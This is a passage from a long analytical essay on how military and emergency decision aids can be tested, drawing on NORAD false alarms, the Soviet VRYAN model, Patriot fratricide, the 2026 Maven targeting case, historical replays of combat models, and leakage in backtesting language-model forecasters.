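Testing the parts separately would not have found this. The House Committee on Government Operations' *Failures of the North American Air Defense Command's (NORAD) Attack Warning Systems* (1981) includes a Pentagon statement that the sensors and the main computer had worked without error. The fault lay in a device that connected the computers to the communication lines, and in a message format in which one wrong digit could report an attack. A simple test, changing a digit in an outgoing message and checking whether anything caught it, would have exposed the weakness. Nobody could have predicted which chip would fail, or when, but the test did not require that knowledge. GAO called both the November and the June failures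 preventable, and attributed them to procedural errors and insufficient software checks of outgoing messages.

Investigators were never completely certain that the chip was at fault. Hart and Goldwater write that NORAD reproduced the error on 6 June by running its equipment in the same configuration as on 3 June. But Brown told Carter in July that NORAD had not been able to make the suspect circuit fail again. The National Security Archive suggests that later attempts to reproduce the error may have failed.

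In November Brown had found "considerable reassurance" in the way people and duplicate sensors had caught the error, but in June he wrote that the new incidents "weaken further my confidence in the computer system". He was also determined that repeated false alarms should not lead officers to ignore a real one.

### Thousands of routine alerts

These incidents were a tiny fraction of what the warning staff dealt with. When a sensor picked up something that might be a missile, duty officers at the command posts held a conference call to evaluate it. If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. A missile attack conference would have included the president. Hart and Goldwater give these counts:

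| Type of conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| On a possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

That is nearly seven routine conferences a day over eighteen months. They resulted from real physical events or from changes to the sensors. The satellites looked for the heat of a missile engine, and other things in the atmosphere and on the ground look similar. Designers could have made the satellites less sensitive, but then they might have missed a launch. Because attacks are so rare, Bayes' rule implies that nearly all alarms from such a system will be false.

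Faulty computing caused only two of the four threat assessment conferences, those of November 1979 and 3 June 1980. Another followed in March 1980, when the Soviet Union fired four missiles from submarines during troop training and one took an unusual path that seemed to lead towards the United States. The remaining conference was in October 1979, when a radar in Oregon registered a falling rocket body as a submarine-launched missile. William Odom, the White House military aide who took the call about it, found it "chilling" and wondered how to use the four or five minutes that remained, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*.

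Bowsher (1985), then head of GAO, told Congress in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* that NORAD had fixed the faults of 1979 and 1980 but that false events continued. He also said that NORAD's computers and those at the other three command posts processed data differently, so they could produce different assessments from the same input. The Air Force had recognised this in 1980 but had resolved only about half of the differences five years later. Comparing screens helped officers in June 1980, but that check is less reliable if computers can disagree even when they are working properly.

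The Air Force also kept up its habit of accepting unfinished equipment. By 1988 it had spent about $72 million on the first unit of a replacement for NORAD's communications computers. GAO's *Attack Warning* (1988) found that the Air Force planned to accept the unit even though critical design deficiencies meant nobody could install it in Cheyenne Mountain. The contractor was to correct the deficiencies in the next stage of development.

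### The Soviet alarm of September 1983

American officers exposed false alarms by checking the sensors, but in the Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983 the error came from the sensors themselves. David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009) describes how a new satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more, and the computer rated the information as highly reliable. Investigators later concluded that a satellite had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile engines.

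Petrov, the duty officer, had no second source that could check the satellite report in time. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a top-secret study by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, estimates that the older Soviet radars could give about 13 minutes' warning of American land-based missiles, and the newer systems about 30. An officer who wanted those radars to confirm a satellite report might have had to wait 17 minutes, more than half the missiles' flight time. Petrov had only his own doubts to go on, because the reported attack was so small and the satellite system was so new.

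Test launches would not have revealed this fault, because they show whether a satellite detects missiles, not what else it might mistake for one. The Soviet military might have found it by running the complete set of satellites for a year without letting them raise an alert, which would have shown how they behaved at every seasonal angle of the sun. The Board dates full coverage of the American missile fields to 1983, so there cannot have been much time for such a trial of the complete system. Even a year-long trial might have missed the fault, since the clouds needed to trigger it might not have appeared at the right moment.

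### VRYAN, a model of Soviet weakness

In the mid-1970s, the KGB, the Soviet security service, built a computer model called VRYAN, a Russian acronym for "surprise nuclear missile attack". It was meant to warn when the Soviet Union had become so weak that the United States might be tempted to strike first. The KGB put it into use in 1979. Most of what is public about it comes from the Board's study, which the US government released in 2015 with parts blacked out.

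According to the Board, VRYAN contained 40,000 weighted data elements on military, political and economic strength. The KGB reportedly chose factors that Soviet experts considered decisive in the Second World War. About 200 employees entered fresh data, and the state planning committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the labour force, natural resources and currency reserves. The model gave the United States a fixed score of 100 and expressed Soviet strength as a share of it:

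| Soviet score | What it meant to the KGB |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The model's result by 1984 |
| 40 | Critical threshold, below which the KGB and the military would tell the leadership that they could not guarantee the country's security |

The score could fall without any change in Soviet strength. If American strength grew by a fifth, a score of 54 would drop to 45 (54 ÷ 1.2), even if the Americans had no thought of attacking.

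VRYAN measured strength, but the danger it was meant to warn of depended on intentions. KGB analysts linked the two by assuming that the United States might launch a surprise attack if it ever gained decisive superiority. The model's data did not bear on that assumption, so more data could not correct it. The model may have been right about the military balance. The Board cites American simulations in which, after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads that their war plans needed. VRYAN could therefore have passed a check of its arithmetic and inputs and still have been useless as a warning of attack.

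The KGB could have tested the premise against the years after 1945, when the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union was recovering from a ruinous war. By VRYAN's logic the danger should have been extreme, yet no attack came. One period without an attack would not have refuted a claim about what the Americans *might* do, but it should have made the KGB doubt that a score of 40 marked any threshold.

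### How the warning fed the alarm

In early 1981 the KGB used a computer program, presumably this one, to prepare an estimate of world trends. According to the estimate, the Soviet Union was losing the Cold War. *A Cold War Conundrum* (Fischer 1997), a CIA monograph, describes it as a long-range forecast to which Soviet leaders reacted as if a hurricane were arriving. In May Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, told a closed meeting of its officers that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack, and announced an intelligence operation to look for signs of it. The operation had almost the same name as the model, RYAN.

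Officers abroad then had to report alarming information even if they did not believe it. These reports alarmed Moscow, which asked for more. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, called this a "vicious circle". *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, examines files of the Stasi, the East German security service, that support much of this account. By the mid-1980s the KGB had a catalogue of 292 indicators, some as minor as activity in the White House car park. Its officers also had to watch for large military exercises, which NATO held every year in any case.

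American agencies unintentionally made matters worse. The Board quotes an FBI finding that some double agents had given the Soviets material about military plans that might suggest preparations for a first strike.

The evidence for a loop is stronger for the agents' reports than for the model. According to a former KGB officer whom Fischer cites, the reports went into the leadership's daily briefings. The Board never saw the individual data elements, so its study cannot show whether the reports also became inputs to VRYAN. Fischer also admits that the exact trigger for the 1981 alert is unclear. The sources do indicate that a gloomy computer estimate came shortly before an order to search for signs of attack, and that the order rewarded finding them.

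Some of the people involved had doubts. In August 1984 a deputy head of KGB foreign intelligence spoke to his East German counterpart, Markus Wolf, about the problem of "not getting deceived" by indicators. Wolf wrote that someone had to keep checking whether developments amounted to a crisis. Yet the monthly reports continued until April 1989, long after relations between the superpowers had improved. A warning operation that continues unchanged whether the danger is rising or falling gives its users little information.

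### How frightened were Soviet leaders?

American analysts disagreed at the time about whether Soviet leaders really feared war, and historians still do. In May and August 1984 the US intelligence agencies formally judged that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of imminent conflict, and that their claims otherwise were propaganda. The Board concluded in 1990 that the fear had been real, at least among some leaders. It pointed to secret speeches and orders, shorter launch times for missile submarines, and unusual alerts during Able Archer, a NATO exercise in November 1983 that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Fischer also thinks the fear was genuine, but adds that the Kremlin exploited it at home and that no confrontation at the time was likely to lead to nuclear war.

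The Stasi files have not settled the argument, because few of them concern Able Archer and East Germany began systematic collection only in 1985. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board could not establish how far the VRYAN model influenced the Soviet leadership, and it found no evidence of military plans tied to the model's score. The Board suspected that the model had some credibility because nearly all the top leaders had trained as engineers and would have liked a method that put numbers on a confusing situation.

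The Board's main complaint about the 1984 estimates was that analysts had defended a single conclusion and explained away the facts that did not fit. It wanted them to set out each major interpretation and weigh it by both the probability that it is correct and the risk to the country if policymakers wrongly reject it. Suppose analysts had put a 90% probability on propaganda and 10% on genuine fear, but judged that wrongly dismissing the fear would be a hundred times as harmful as wrongly dismissing the propaganda. The weighted risks would be 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for propaganda and 0.1 × 100 = 10 for fear. The less likely interpretation should then have had more influence on decisions such as how NATO ran its exercises.

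This is good advice for anyone designing an aid that reports a confidence score, because a single score hides the second weight. But it can go wrong if people apply it to only one kind of error. The KGB, in effect, gave great weight to the harm of missing an American attack, which is why it searched so hard for one. A fair comparison also has to include the harm of believing in an attack that isn't coming, which for a nuclear power could mean starting a war.

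### Patriot in 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks objects in the sky and classifies them by type, such as aircraft, ballistic missiles or anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. It is a borderline decision aid because in one mode it recommends a target and the crew decides whether to fire, while in another it fires unless the crew intervenes.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On the night of 22–23 March, the software classified a British Tornado returning to Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, and a US battery shot it down, killing its crew of two. On 2 April, the software classified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and Patriot missiles hit it, killing the pilot.

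The British Ministry of Defence published its findings on the Tornado in 2004. The classification rules covered many kinds of anti-radiation missile, when they could have been limited to the threats Iraq posed. The aircraft did not answer the battery's electronic request to identify itself, probably because its equipment had lost power. The battery lacked its full communications equipment, so its crew could not easily consult the wider air picture. They had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had concentrated on recognising threats rather than false alarms.

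Training exercises and operational tests had already revealed Patriot's weaknesses. In a January 2005 report, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon on technology, found that Patriot's identification system had performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many training exercises. The board could not understand why nobody had mustered the will to fix it. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied the incidents for the Army, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that operational tests had also shown the software misclassifying objects, and that later upgrades and training never properly dealt with the problem.

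The exercises had produced accurate results about one component, but commanders sent the system to war anyway. The exercises may not have shown how much the mix of targets would matter. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition sorties, while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. It judged that Patriot had intercepted eight of the missiles and probably the ninth. Patriot's design was suited to heavy missile attack, its procedure was largely automatic, and its crew was trained to trust that procedure. With so many friendly aircraft in the sky, even a very small chance of misclassifying each one was likely to produce a disaster.

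Buyers could have anticipated this on paper, because they knew before the invasion that friendly aircraft would vastly outnumber Iraqi missiles. They could have asked how many misclassifications to expect, which a success rate against missiles does not measure, however high it is.

### Maven and the school in Minab

Before the war with Iran, US units had tried Maven, the targeting system described earlier, in exercises, and at least one set of test figures became public. Katrina Manson reported in Bloomberg's *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (2024) that soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time and did worse in snow. Those figures are old by the standards of AI and cover only object recognition in images.

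In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). That is an average of one every 86 seconds across many teams working at once. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

Accounts of the cause differ. Press reports, citing US officials, blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings, and overreliance on AI. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly used Claude, Anthropic's language model, at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, The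 Next Web reported.

These statements could all be true, because software can work as designed and still present an old record of a building as a current target, which a human then approves. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so it is not publicly established whether Maven proposed the school, whether a person added it, what the screen showed about the age of the information, or how long anyone looked at it. Until those details are available, the case supports no conclusion about Maven's error rate, and it does not prove that the AI failed or that it didn't.

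If outdated intelligence was the cause, analysts could have detected the problem before the war by comparing a random sample of the target list with recent imagery and counting how many sites had changed use. Measuring how well the software recognises tanks would not have revealed it. Excessive reliance is harder to test for because it depends on the pace of the work, and it is hard to reproduce a pace of 1,000 targets a day in an exercise with people who believe that lives depend on each one.

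### What a service record can support

A buyer will have trouble finding either the numerator or the denominator of a failure rate in records like these. In March 1978, Brzezinski (1978), in *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, told Carter that the warning system had produced seven false alarms since 1960, and that NORAD's commander had expressed no confidence in any of them. Three months later, a computer mistake at a radar site set off another emergency conference, which lasted seven minutes according to Odom (1978) in *Daily Report Item*. Yet the Senate investigators counted 78 conferences on possible threats in 1979 alone. The count depends on what qualifies as a false alarm. Before June 1980, nobody kept records of false data created by NORAD's own computers, though spokesmen guessed that it happened two or three times a year.

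Successes leave even fewer records. Nobody opens an inquiry when a warning system correctly ignores a forest fire, or when an analyst using Maven notices a playground and removes a building from the target list. Published failures therefore make a system look worse than it is. Secrecy has the opposite effect, since governments kept many documents on NORAD and VRYAN classified for decades and may still be withholding others. There is no reason to expect these two biases to cancel out.

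Service records are much better at showing how systems fail than how often. One case is enough to prove that test data can reach a live display, or that a crew can fire on a friendly aircraft when the software misidentifies it as a missile. Testers can turn each known failure into a requirement for the next system. If operators log every output, including the uneventful ones, the record can also give a fair estimate of the peacetime false-alarm rate. It cannot give a miss rate for nuclear attacks, because no warning system has faced one.

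People and machines together produced the good outcomes. Hart and Goldwater concluded that in June 1980 "the total system worked properly", because people had correctly evaluated what the machines got wrong. But they also asked whether the same officers could have recognised a real attack that began amid stray data. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his criticism, the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that the outcome might have been worse if the false alerts had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious political crisis. Neither concern can be tested against the record, because it contains no such case.

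These incidents give some idea of what people needed to catch a false alarm. The officers at SAC and the Pentagon had several minutes and a separate view of the sensors, while the Patriot crew had one minute and no easy way to check. Software that fuses every source into a single alert with a confidence score could leave a warning officer in the Patriot crew's position, even if it is more accurate than NORAD's old computers. Before citing forty years of officers catching false alarms as a reason to trust the new system, a buyer should find out whether its users can still see the raw sensor data.

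## Replaying past wars and crises

A new aid has no service record, but testers can run it on emergencies that happened before it existed. They give it what people knew at the time and compare its output with what followed. This is historical replay, which forecasters call backtesting. Unlike an exercise, it uses events in which the danger was real.

### How a replay works

1. Testers choose the cases by a rule that they write down first. For land warfare they have plenty to choose from: the U.S. Army Concepts Analysis Agency's *CAA Database of Battles 1990* (1990) lists more than 600 battles fought between 1600 and 1973, with each side's strength and losses. For a warning aid, the rule must also let in quiet years and crises that fizzled out, because only those show how often it raises a false alarm. The years after 1945 would have been such a case for VRYAN.
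2. They freeze the information at a chosen date. The aid gets the reports that existed then, including the wrong ones, and nothing written later.
3. They run the aid and save its output.
4. They compare the output with events, using a measure chosen in advance. They score a simple rival in the same way, such as the forecasts that officers made at the time.
5. They repeat all this on cases that played no part in building or adjusting the aid.

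Hospitals can supply thousands of patient records for testing a decision aid. Wars and crises are fewer and less alike, and developers who have used all their cases to adjust an aid may have none left for the final test.

### Combat models and old battles

One of the most thorough replays used the Battle of the Bulge, the German offensive in the Ardennes in the winter of 1944–45. Between 1987 and 1990, a team of about sixteen people searched American, British and German archives for the records of every division on both sides. Lawrence, who managed the project, reports in *Validation Data Bases Available (Ardennes)* (2019) that the database they built gives each unit's strength, equipment, losses, ammunition and fuel for every day of the battle.

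*Ardennes Campaign Simulation* (Bauman, 1996) describes how the Army then ran its combat model STOCEM from the real starting positions. STOCEM moves units and calculates losses in twelve-hour steps. Its results depend partly on chance, so Bauman ran the campaign 16 times and compared the average with what actually happened.

| Measure | STOCEM's result compared with history |
|---|---|
| Shape of the German advance after eight days | Similar in the centre, but almost no advance in the south, where the Germans had gained 13 km on average |
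| US and British casualties | About 12% too high |
| German casualties | About 44% too high |
| German tanks lost | Almost double |
| German anti-tank weapons and mortars lost | Mostly three to six times too many |
| US and British artillery pieces lost | Almost none, when the real figure was 195 |

The overall error was only 12% because larger errors cancelled out. In the model, the proportion of US and British casualties who were killed or wounded was almost twice the real figure, and the proportion captured or missing was only about a third of the real figure. Oreskes and colleagues had warned that a model can match reality because its errors cancel out.

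Bauman counted the artillery result in the model's favour, arguing that losses were negligible in both the model and history if one discounted the effects of the initial German breakthrough. This is too generous, because STOCEM could not represent the breakthrough, a surprise attack that overran American positions, and a commander would most want an aid to work in that situation.

The replay also gave the model information about the course of the battle that nobody at Allied headquarters had on 16 December 1944. It made each unit available on the day when the records first show it fighting, and it sent reinforcements to the sector where they had actually gone. This was a reasonable way to test how the model calculates losses, but an aid at the headquarters would not have had that information.

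Bauman acknowledged that the real campaign is a single sample of the ways it could have gone, and nobody knows how widely those vary. Part of the 44% error may therefore reflect chance rather than a flaw in the model. He also wrote that adjusting STOCEM to fit the Ardennes would prove nothing until someone tested the adjusted model on a different campaign. The Army had already built a second database for this purpose, on the 1943 Battle of Kursk. According to the Dupuy Institute, a research organisation that studies historical combat data, nobody ever used it to validate a model.

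Some simple formulas have done no better. Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, note that war models widely use Lanchester's equations to calculate losses. Let *A* and *B* be the sizes of two armies. Under the square law, each army loses troops at a rate proportional to the size of the other:

d*A*/d*t* = −*bB* and d*B*/d*t* = −*aA*,

where *a* and *b* measure how deadly each army is. Under the linear law, both rates are proportional to the product *AB*. *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) tested these laws on data from the whole campaign and found that neither fitted. The study derived a new form of the equations from the same data, so the new form would need another battle to test it.

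### A model built from history

Trevor Dupuy, a retired US Army colonel, built his model, the TNDM, from historical battles. Its predecessor had been validated mainly on battles between divisions. Analysts then began using the TNDM for battalions, which are far smaller, although only 16 battles in the original database had fewer than 5,000 people on one side, according to *Validating A Combat Model (Part II)* (Lawrence, 2019).

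In 1996 the Dupuy Institute replayed 76 battalion battles, from the First World War onwards. Part IV (2019) of Lawrence's series describes the procedure. Analysts first ran each battle as if both sides fought equally well. They compared the result with the real one to work out how much better one side must have fought, then ran the battle again with that figure. Lawrence kept strictly to this routine to prevent tinkering. Even so, the second run was not a forecast, because it used a figure derived from the battle's actual outcome.

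The model predicted too few casualties in battles against the Japanese, and Lawrence found that multiplying both sides' predicted losses by 2.5 corrected this. He added another multiplier for battles shorter than four hours. Each correction came from only seven battles. To his surprise, the factor of 2.5 also worked for later wars involving Vietnamese communist forces, which he thought were similarly willing to accept losses. This is some evidence that the correction reflects a real effect, though he had already looked at the data when he drew up the list of armies.

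Lawrence reports in a follow-up to *Time and the TNDM* (1996) that after these corrections, the model predicted the attacker's losses to within five percentage points in 70% of the First World War battles, almost 75% of the Second World War battles and 60% of the later ones. The measure is lenient when losses are low. If an attacker loses 1% of its troops, a forecast of 5% counts as a good fit even though it is five times the actual figure. Lawrence acknowledged that critics would call his corrections "fudges" and planned to test them on a second set of battles.

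Analysts still disagree about whether such exercises are worthwhile. In 2018 Alt, Morey and Larimer wrote that models involving human behaviour "do not often lend themselves to empirical validation" of outputs such as casualties. The Dupuy Institute's *Validating Attrition* replied that people had done such validation several times, and cited the Ardennes study, a 2005 comparison of six methods of estimating casualties and a 2006 test of the TNDM. The institute is right that casualty counts can be checked. But a decision aid for commanders also has to anticipate what people will decide, and the testers in the Ardennes replay had fixed some of those decisions in advance.

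### Casualty forecasts before the 1991 Gulf War

Several people published forecasts of American casualties before US-led forces drove Iraq out of Kuwait, so they could not have known the result. The Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the 1990-1991 Gulf War Forecasts* (2016) compares the forecasts. Dupuy's figure below comes from Dupuy (1991), in *Accuracy of Pre-Kuwait War Forecasts*.

| Forecaster | Date | US casualties |
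|---|---|---|
| Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Security Council, according to press reports | September 1990 | 20,000–30,000 killed and wounded |
| Barry Posen, from casualty rates in earlier wars | November 1990 | 4,000–10,000 |
| Joshua Epstein, from a combat model | December 1990 | 3,000–16,000 |
| Trevor Dupuy, from the TNDM | By January 1991 | 5,759 in the scenario he preferred |
| John Mearsheimer, from a qualitative comparison of the armies | January 1991 | Fewer than 1,000 killed |
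| **Actual result** | | **148 killed and 467 wounded in action** |

The official estimate was more than 30 times too high, Dupuy's was about nine times too high, and even the bottom of Epstein's range was nearly five times too high. Dupuy gave a margin of error of 50%, so his estimate allowed for as few as about 2,900 casualties.

Part of his error came from his inputs to the model. He assumed 480,000 Iraqi troops, the figure in public reports. The Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the TNDA 1990-91 Gulf War Forecast* (2016) cites a later Air Force survey that put the number at 336,000 in January 1991, and at 200,000–220,000 by the start of the ground attack, after bombing and desertions. Testers need to run the replay with the corrected numbers to test the model itself, and again with the wrong ones to see what advice a commander would actually have received.

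In March 1991 Dupuy recalculated the ground war using what was then known about the bombing, the surprise and the poor performance of the Iraqi troops. His model now gave 496 casualties. He compared this with an actual total of 423, but his own figures of 95 killed and 368 wounded add up to 463, so the estimate was 7% too high, not the 17% his total implied. However, this doesn't show that the model could have predicted the result, because the information that improved its estimate came from the war.

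Mearsheimer, who used no computer model, came closest, but one war is too few to show that judgement beats calculation. In *Forecasting Approaches in Operations Desert Shield and Desert Storm*, Anderson (2020) compared Dupuy with planners at the US Third Army, who expected up to 20,000 casualties in the first five days, and argued that a model based on historical data would have served them better. Anderson gives Dupuy's forecast as 3,337, not 5,759. Dupuy had published estimates for several scenarios, so anyone who scores him afterwards must decide which one counts. In a replay, testers should decide which estimate they will score before they run the aid.

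The forecasts also shared a mistake, so they were not independent checks on one another. Epstein told the Los Angeles Times (1991) that the Iraqis had not resisted, although nearly everyone had expected them to. Overestimates can also do harm. Anderson argues that the Army's high forecast led it to prioritize medical supplies over combat power.

### The "base of sand"

In early 1990, before Iraq invaded Kuwait, RAND researchers Davis and Blumenthal first circulated the critique later published as *The Base of Sand Problem* (1991). They wrote that the Pentagon was buying ever better computers and displays while showing little interest in whether the models were right.

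Military organisations made little use of historical data when deciding whether to accept a model. They wanted a new model to give the same answers as the old one, only faster, and to agree with the impressions of the most senior officer concerned. A model could therefore pass because it repeated its predecessor's mistakes. Many models also omitted surprise and strategy, or left them implicit in the data. Officers who trained on these models came away believing that an attack fails without a large advantage in numbers. In November 1990, when the United States was considering an attack on Iraqi forces, most of the analytic community was using models that dealt almost entirely with defence.

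Davis and Blumenthal also explained why a model can fit the past well and predict badly. Historically, the ratio of the two armies' numbers has been unrelated to who won. A model can explain the outcomes by adjusting for terrain, preparation, training and organisation, but some of those values may be unknown until the battle is over. When Dupuy recalculated his Gulf War forecast using values he learned afterwards, it fell by more than 90%.

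They wanted a new Pentagon office to promote a real science of war, with shared data and published tests. Davis (1992), in *Generalizing Concepts and Methods of Verification, Validation, and Accreditation*, later treated history as one kind of evidence alongside field tests, laboratory data and exercises, and added that people can usually judge a model's validity only for a specific application. By that standard, the Ardennes replay gives some evidence of how well STOCEM calculates losses in a large land campaign, but very little about its value in a crisis where both sides are trying not to fight.

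### Predicting conflict, and predicting more of the same

Other systems try to forecast where conflict will occur. The best-known American example is the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS), which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started in 2007. It uses computer-coded news reports and other data to forecast rebellions, insurgencies, ethnic or religious violence, and domestic and international crises. Its developers can run it on data from past months and count how often its forecasts were right.

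That count can be very misleading, because most countries stay at war or at peace from one month to the next. Suppose 20 of 100 countries are at war, and over the next month one of them makes peace and another country goes to war. A rule that copies this month's list would be right about 98 of the 100 countries but would miss the new war. If testers instead measured the share of new wars it caught among the 80 countries that had been at peace, its score would fall from 98% to zero.

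Suppose another model also expects every current war to continue, but flags four of the peaceful countries, including the one where war breaks out. It is right about 96 countries, so its overall accuracy is lower than the copying rule's, even though it caught the only new war. Three of its four warnings were false, and whether that is acceptable depends on what a government does with a warning. These numbers are illustrative, but the same problem arises for any system that forecasts conflict. Developers should report results for new conflicts separately, including both the share of those conflicts that the system caught and the share of its warnings that proved right.

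### When the aid has read how history ended

Ordinary software contains only what its engineers put into it, so they can limit it to what was known at the time by withholding later files. A language model has been trained on text written long after most of the events in a replay, so it may give the right answer because that answer was in its training data.

*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) explains how a model can learn the answer to a test question without having seen the question. Suppose testers ask a model to forecast as of January 2022, but its training data run to 2025. Events in between shaped both the correct answer and the text written in those years. For example, an article about Ukrainian refugees in Poland reveals that there was an invasion even if it never describes it.

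The study defines the damage from leakage as the difference between the model's measured error rate in the replay and its honest error rate, meaning the rate it would have using only legitimate information. If the measured error is 0.08 and the honest error would be 0.20, leakage has hidden 0.12, or more than half of the true error. Nobody can observe the honest error directly for old events, so it has to be estimated, and the adjusted score is only as accurate as that estimate.

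*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) found that telling a model to ignore everything after a certain date fails because language models cannot reliably date their own knowledge. It proposes TimeSPEC, which splits the model's reasoning into single claims, works out when each became known, and makes the model try again if any came after the cutoff. The final answer may use only claims that pass this check. The study reports little leakage of later knowledge and little loss of accuracy. But a model could cite only facts from before the cutoff and still be suspiciously confident in the right outcome, and checking its stated reasons might not reveal why.

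*TEMPO* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to reward a model for reasoning from information available at the time. The researchers prove that leakage falls steadily under this training and, given a further mathematical condition, approaches zero. The guarantee is only as strong as the reward's ability to detect leaks. Buyers also face a practical problem, because if testers retrain a model for the replay, or add checks that its users won't have, they are no longer testing the aid that officers will use.

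Testers could instead disguise the case by changing names, places and dates. If the model can still name the real event, the disguise has failed, but even if it can't, it may have recognised the pattern. A heavier disguise, such as moving the crisis to an invented continent, changes distances, alliances and history, which may change the right answer.

A model trained only on text from before the crisis would not know how it ended, provided that no later documents slipped into the training data. But it would be a different model from the one on offer, so a good score would not automatically carry over. For events of several decades ago, it would also have far less text to learn from, and a poor score might reflect that shortage.

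The cleanest test uses events that happen after the model's training ends. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes the ideal version, in which testers ask about the future, record the forecasts and wait. But crises are so rare that developers will have replaced the model long before it has faced enough of them for the rule of three to give a useful bound.

Instead of waiting for new events, testers can use events that took place after training ended but before the test. The materials given to the model can still reveal the outcome. In one example from *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, a search restricted to earlier dates returned an article on how the US Electoral College works. The article was relevant to the query only because of the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, so its appearance was a clue. The choice of questions can also give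 away the answer. Testers often write questions from news reports, and newspapers rarely report that something didn't happen, so a model that guesses "yes, it happened" will do better in the replay than in real use.

Nuclear crises have the opposite bias. No crisis so far has ended in nuclear war between states, so an aid that always predicts no nuclear war gets a perfect score in every replay. It would get the same score whether the real risk each time was one in a thousand or one in ten.

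### The Cuban missile crisis

On the morning of 16 October 1962, President Kennedy learned that a U-2 spy plane had photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. Suppose testers compile a file of the information available at that moment. It would include the photographs, reports from refugees, Soviet assurances that the weapons in Cuba were defensive, and a September estimate in which American intelligence judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put such missiles there. The file must leave out everything people learned decades later from Soviet archives and veterans, but testers can use that material to mark the answers.

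| Question for the aid | Can the replay score it? |
|---|---|
| Are there nuclear warheads in Cuba? | Yes. There were, though American intelligence did not confirm it during the crisis. |
| How many Soviet troops are there? | Yes. There were more than 40,000, roughly four times the American estimate. |
| Will the Soviet Union withdraw the missiles if the United States blockades Cuba? | Only in part. It did, but Kennedy also promised not to invade and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. |
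| Would an air strike on the missile sites have led to war? | No. Kennedy did not order one. |

Testers can score probabilities as well as yes-or-no answers. A common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it was false. The warheads were in Cuba, so an aid that gave that a 70% chance would receive a penalty of (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09, and one that gave it 20% would receive 0.64. A single question can't show which aid is better overall, because things with a 20% chance happen one time in five. Testers would need many questions from many separate crises.

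The peaceful end of the Cuban missile crisis, the best-documented nuclear crisis in history, is weak evidence of how dangerous the crisis was. Suppose one aid put the risk of war under a blockade at one in three, and another put it at one in a hundred. The first gave peace a 67% chance and the second 99%, so the peaceful outcome favours the second by a factor of only about 1.5. An officer who had considered the two estimates equally plausible beforehand should now put 60% on the lower one and 40% on the higher one, even though they call for very different decisions.

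The replay provides even less evidence about the air strike. Kennedy's advisers did not know that Soviet forces in Cuba had short-range nuclear weapons as well as the missiles in the photographs. The later discovery of these weapons makes an attack followed by an invasion look more dangerous than it did in 1962. But we can't know whether a Soviet commander would have fired them or what Kennedy would have done next, because neither had to make that choice. We therefore can't use history to prove that an aid was wrong to recommend the air strike, even though Kennedy decided against it.

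If the aid is a language model, even the top half of the table is unreliable, because the model's training data includes accounts of the warheads and the troops. Changing "Cuba" to "an island ally" is unlikely to keep the model from recognizing such a famous story. The scorable questions have to come from more obscure or more recent crises, where the archives are often still closed and testers may not know the answers themselves.

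## Checking triage methods against casualty records

Replaying past cases works better for triage than for nuclear crises, because hospitals hold records of hundreds of thousands of injured people, and doctors usually find out what was wrong with each patient. Researchers have long used these records to check the rules on triage cards. Developers of AI aids now use these records too, along with actors, mannequins and written cases.

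### How responders sort casualties

Responders carry out mass-casualty triage when there are more injured people than they can treat at once. Popular Science's *DARPA wants to modernize how first responders do triage during disasters* describes the usual four categories, which responders mark with coloured tags:

- **Minimal (green):** minor injuries.
- **Delayed (yellow):** serious injuries that do not threaten life immediately.
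- **Immediate (red):** severe injuries that prompt treatment would probably make survivable.
- **Expectant (black):** dead, or likely to die soon.

One common rule for assigning the tags is START, short for "simple triage and rapid treatment". A responder goes through these steps for each casualty and stops as soon as one of them gives a colour:

1. Tell everyone who can walk to go to a meeting point. They are green for now.
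2. Check whether the casualty is breathing. If not, open the airway. Someone who then starts breathing is red, and someone who doesn't is black.
3. Count the breaths. More than 30 a minute means red.
4. Feel for a pulse at the wrist. No pulse means red.
5. Give a simple command, such as "squeeze my hand". Someone who can't follow it is red, and everyone else is yellow.

START is quick because it leaves out much, including the casualty's age and the type of wound. A man who is bleeding slowly inside but can still walk gets a green tag and keeps it until somebody checks him again.

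### Measuring the errors

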